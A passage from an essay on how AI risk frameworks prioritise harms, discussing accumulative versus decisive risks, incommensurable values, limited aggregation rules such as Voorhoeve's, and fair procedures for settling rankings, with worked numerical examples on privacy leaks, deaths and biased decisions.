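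Hugging Face also suggested that the largest developers would more readily agree to keep working on the listed risks because they had already published safety frameworks about them. It said this made it harder for people outside the industry to get their own concerns recognized. It also put small developers at a disadvantage, because they depend on shared research, and research is hard to share when there is no agreed evidence for a risk.

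Hugging Face hosts openly available models, so it had an interest in a list that suited small developers. Its judgement of which hazards are remote also dates from 2024, and models have become much more capable since. But neither point answers the objection about who chose the list, because companies that choose the categories may overlook harms that fall mainly on people who are not their customers or staff.

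### How small harms build up

Low-ranked harms can also contribute to the top-ranked disasters. Kasirzadeh distinguishes "decisive" existential risks, such as a sudden takeover by a superintelligent AI, from "accumulative" ones, in which many smaller disruptions weaken society until a shock causes an irreversible collapse. Climate change similarly builds up from emissions that each seem minor.

In Kasirzadeh's scenario, set in 2040, automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. Surveillance is everywhere, and fake content has destroyed much of the trust between people. An AI-driven cyberattack then cuts power across three continents. Markets crash, disinformation hinders the recovery, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

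The shock in this scenario is a large cyberattack, which the EU code and OpenAI already treat as a priority. The lower-ranked harms matter because they make the attack harder to survive. Suppose there is a 5% chance of such an attack, and that it would cause a permanent collapse 1% of the time in a society with strong institutions but 10% of the time in one with weak institutions. The risk of collapse is then 0.05% with strong institutions and 0.5% with weak ones. Keeping institutions strong would reduce the risk as much as cutting the chance of an attack from 5% to 0.5%. Scoring each harm separately would leave out this effect.

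Kasirzadeh considers the objection that past civilisations collapsed without ending humanity, and replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, as COVID-19 showed when a local outbreak disrupted economies everywhere. This reply is only half convincing, because the pandemic showed how fast a shock can spread, but the world also recovered from it.

Kasirzadeh also wants researchers to pay equal attention to decisive and accumulative risks. The scenario alone can't justify this, because it includes no estimate of its likelihood. Regulators in different sectors could supply some of the missing evidence if they shared data, as proposed, much as financial regulators track threats to the whole banking system. Even then, the argument would raise the ranking only of harms that make a collapse more likely. A leak that ruins one person's life but has no wider effects would still rank lowest.

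### Harms without a common scale

Some people reject weights because they think harms such as death and loss of privacy are incommensurable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* recommends using that word for things that share no cardinal scale, meaning a scale that shows how much better one thing is than another. Others, such as the philosopher Joseph Raz, reserve it for cases where neither thing is better and the two aren't equally good. Gardbaum stresses in *Law, incommensurability, and expression* that people can sometimes rank two options even if they can't measure them precisely on one scale.

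Cass Sunstein defends the milder claim in *Incommensurability and Valuation in Law*. He argues that people value things in many ways, and that no single metric captures them all. The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson similarly argues that to treat some goods as if they had a price is to misunderstand why people value them.

Suppose a panel compares preventing 500 unfair job rejections with preventing 1,500 account break-ins, and thinks that neither is better. If the two were exactly equal, with one rejection weighted the same as three break-ins, then preventing 501 rejections would have to be better than preventing the break-ins. The panel may well deny that one extra rejection makes that difference. The philosopher Ruth Chang describes such options as "on a par", meaning that people can compare them, but neither is better and they aren't equal. Yet the panel may be quite sure that preventing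 50,000 rejections would be better than preventing the 1,500 break-ins.

The panel therefore has a range of acceptable exchange rates rather than an exact one. Suppose it accepts anything from two to four break-ins per unfair rejection. In the earlier example of three safeguards, the misuse monitor ranked first only if a rejection was less than about 1.7 times as bad as a break-in, so the panel can rule out the monitor as its first choice without agreeing on a precise figure. It can't yet choose between the other two, because within its range the data filter ranks first below about 2.5 and the bias audit ranks first above that. Incommensurability of this kind rules out exact weights, but the panel can still state its weights explicitly as a range.

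If harms could not be compared at all, even a range of weights would be unjustified, but so would an unstated ranking. Someone who believes that a death cannot be compared with a million leaked records has no grounds for defending a framework that ranks the death first.

Anderson's worry about prices is harder to dismiss, since people may take a dollar figure to mean that paying the money makes the harm acceptable. But a weight doesn't have to imply this. Sunstein himself later co-wrote guidance for US officials on the value of a statistical life. An agency uses that figure, $14.2 million, to decide which safety measures to fund, without allowing anyone to cause a death by paying that amount.

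### A million privacy breaches against one life

Even people who accept a common scale may doubt that small harms can add up to outweigh a large one. The philosopher T. M. Scanlon imagined a technician, Jones, suffering painful electric shocks in a television station during a World Cup match. Rescuing him at once would interrupt the broadcast. Scanlon thought the rescuers should do so however many people were watching. As Hart points out, adding up the harms would favour the viewers if there were enough of them, even if the interruption were no worse for each of them than a fleeting itch.

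Refusing ever to add up harms leads to other odd results. Voorhoeve (2014), in *How should we aggregate competing claims?*, starts from two common judgements. Many people would save a large number from being permanently bedridden before saving one person from death. They would also save one person from death before sparing any number of people a very minor harm. Voorhoeve's rule, "Aggregate Relevant Claims", fits both. Patrick Tomlin's *On Limited Aggregation* sets it out in steps, which come to roughly this:

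1. Everyone with something at stake has a claim to help.
2. A claim is stronger the more the person would gain, and the worse off they are to begin with.
3. A claim counts only if it is strong enough compared with the strongest claim on the other side.
4. The right choice satisfies the greatest total of the claims that count.

Suppose a regulator can either save one person's life or prevent a leak that affects a million people. Let the claim to be saved from death have a strength of 1, and let competing claims count only if they reach 0.1. A leaked email address gives its owner a claim of 0.0001. A leaked home address gives someone hiding from a violent partner a claim of 0.2.

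| What leaks | Total of all claims | Total of claims that count | What the rule recommends |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million email addresses | 100 | 0 | Save the life |
| 999,000 email addresses and 1,000 hidden home addresses | About 300 | 200 | Prevent the leak |

Simple addition favours preventing the leak in both cases. Under Voorhoeve's rule, the answer depends on whose data is in the file. A severity scale that only counts the people affected would rate both leaks the same.

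Critics object that such rules are inconsistent, because adding the same claim to both sides can reverse the result. With the same cut-off of a tenth, ten people with claims of 0.05 each win against one person with a claim of 0.3, by 0.5 to 0.3. Now add a dying person, with a claim of 1, to each side. The claims of 0.05 no longer count, because they are less than a tenth of the competing claim of 1, so the ten people's side loses by 1 to 1.3.

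Mann, in *The relevance view*, defends Voorhoeve's approach against Tomlin's criticisms of its logic. *Limited Aggregation's Non-Fatal Non-Dilemma* accepts that groups that lose separately can win when combined, but argues that this is not devastating. That may be right for a single rescue, but it is more troubling for a regulator, who could remove a privacy problem from the calculation by assessing it together with a deadly one.

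Probability causes a further problem, because frameworks usually deal with risks before anyone knows who will suffer. Suppose that a million people each face a one-in-a-million risk of death, instead of one identified person facing certain death. If the regulator multiplies each claim by its probability, each person has a claim of only 0.000001. That is a hundredth of the claim of someone whose email address will certainly leak, so the risk of death no longer counts and preventing the leak takes priority. The regulator can avoid this by considering the one expected death instead of each person's chance of dying, but then it has to treat the expected victims of a leak in the same way. Limited aggregation therefore gives a good reason to put an identified person's life ahead of a million trivial leaks, but much weaker support for a general rule that puts every risk of death ahead of every risk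 to privacy.

### Settling a ranking when people disagree

People who understand these arguments may still choose different weights, but a fair procedure can at least give those who lose a reason to accept the result. In the 1990s, the philosopher Norman Daniels and the psychiatrist James Sabin proposed such a procedure for health insurers, who have to refuse to cover some treatments. Under their proposal, an insurer must publish its decisions and reasons, rely on reasons that fair-minded people would consider relevant, and hear appeals, and someone must make sure that it does.

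The EU code's drafters met part of this standard when they published their reasons for removing discrimination from the compulsory list. Specific reasons are more useful than a general statement that a developer focuses on the risks that matter most, because critics can test them. If a developer says it left out a harm because another law covers it, for example, critics can look for cases that the law misses.

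Procedures also differ in who takes part. Kasirzadeh contrasts the National Environmental Policy Act, which emphasises public participation, with the heavily quantitative methods that US agencies used from the 1960s to the 1980s, which struggle with harms that are hard to measure. The safety frameworks of AI companies follow a different model, in which each organisation manages its own risks. Hugging Face wanted an outside body, such as the AI Office's scientific panel, to coordinate research on which risks matter, and developers to supply the information.

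Independent experts would reduce conflicts of interest, but they wouldn't necessarily represent the people who bear the harms. Some of those people are hard to consult. Rejected applicants may not know that a model rejected them, and the future generations who would lose most from a permanent catastrophe don't exist yet. An organiser could appoint representatives for both groups, but the number of seats each group got would then affect how much weight its harms received.

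Participants can also look for rankings that hold under every weighting they consider reasonable. Suppose they are comparing three risks from a widely used model and disagree about whether one death is as bad as 50 serious rights violations or 1,000. The figures in this example are invented.

| Risk | Deaths a year | Serious rights violations a year | Total in deaths, if 50 violations equal one | Total in deaths, if 1,000 violations equal one |
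|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous medical advice | 10 | 100 | 12 | 10.1 |
| Faulty engineering code | 5 | 50 | 6 | 5.05 |
| Biased benefit decisions | 2 | 2,000 | 42 | 4 |

Everyone can agree that the medical advice is worse than the engineering code, because it causes more of both harms. The biased decisions are the worst of the three if fewer than about 240 violations are as bad as one death, and the least bad if it takes more than 650. The participants therefore have no agreed basis for putting biased decisions in a lower tier based on severity.

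If the participants accept a wide enough range of weights, few rankings will hold under all of them, and someone will still have to divide the budget. One workable rule would be to guarantee a full assessment to any harm that ranks first under weights at least one participant is willing to defend in public. In this example, medical advice and biased decisions would qualify, and the engineering code would not.
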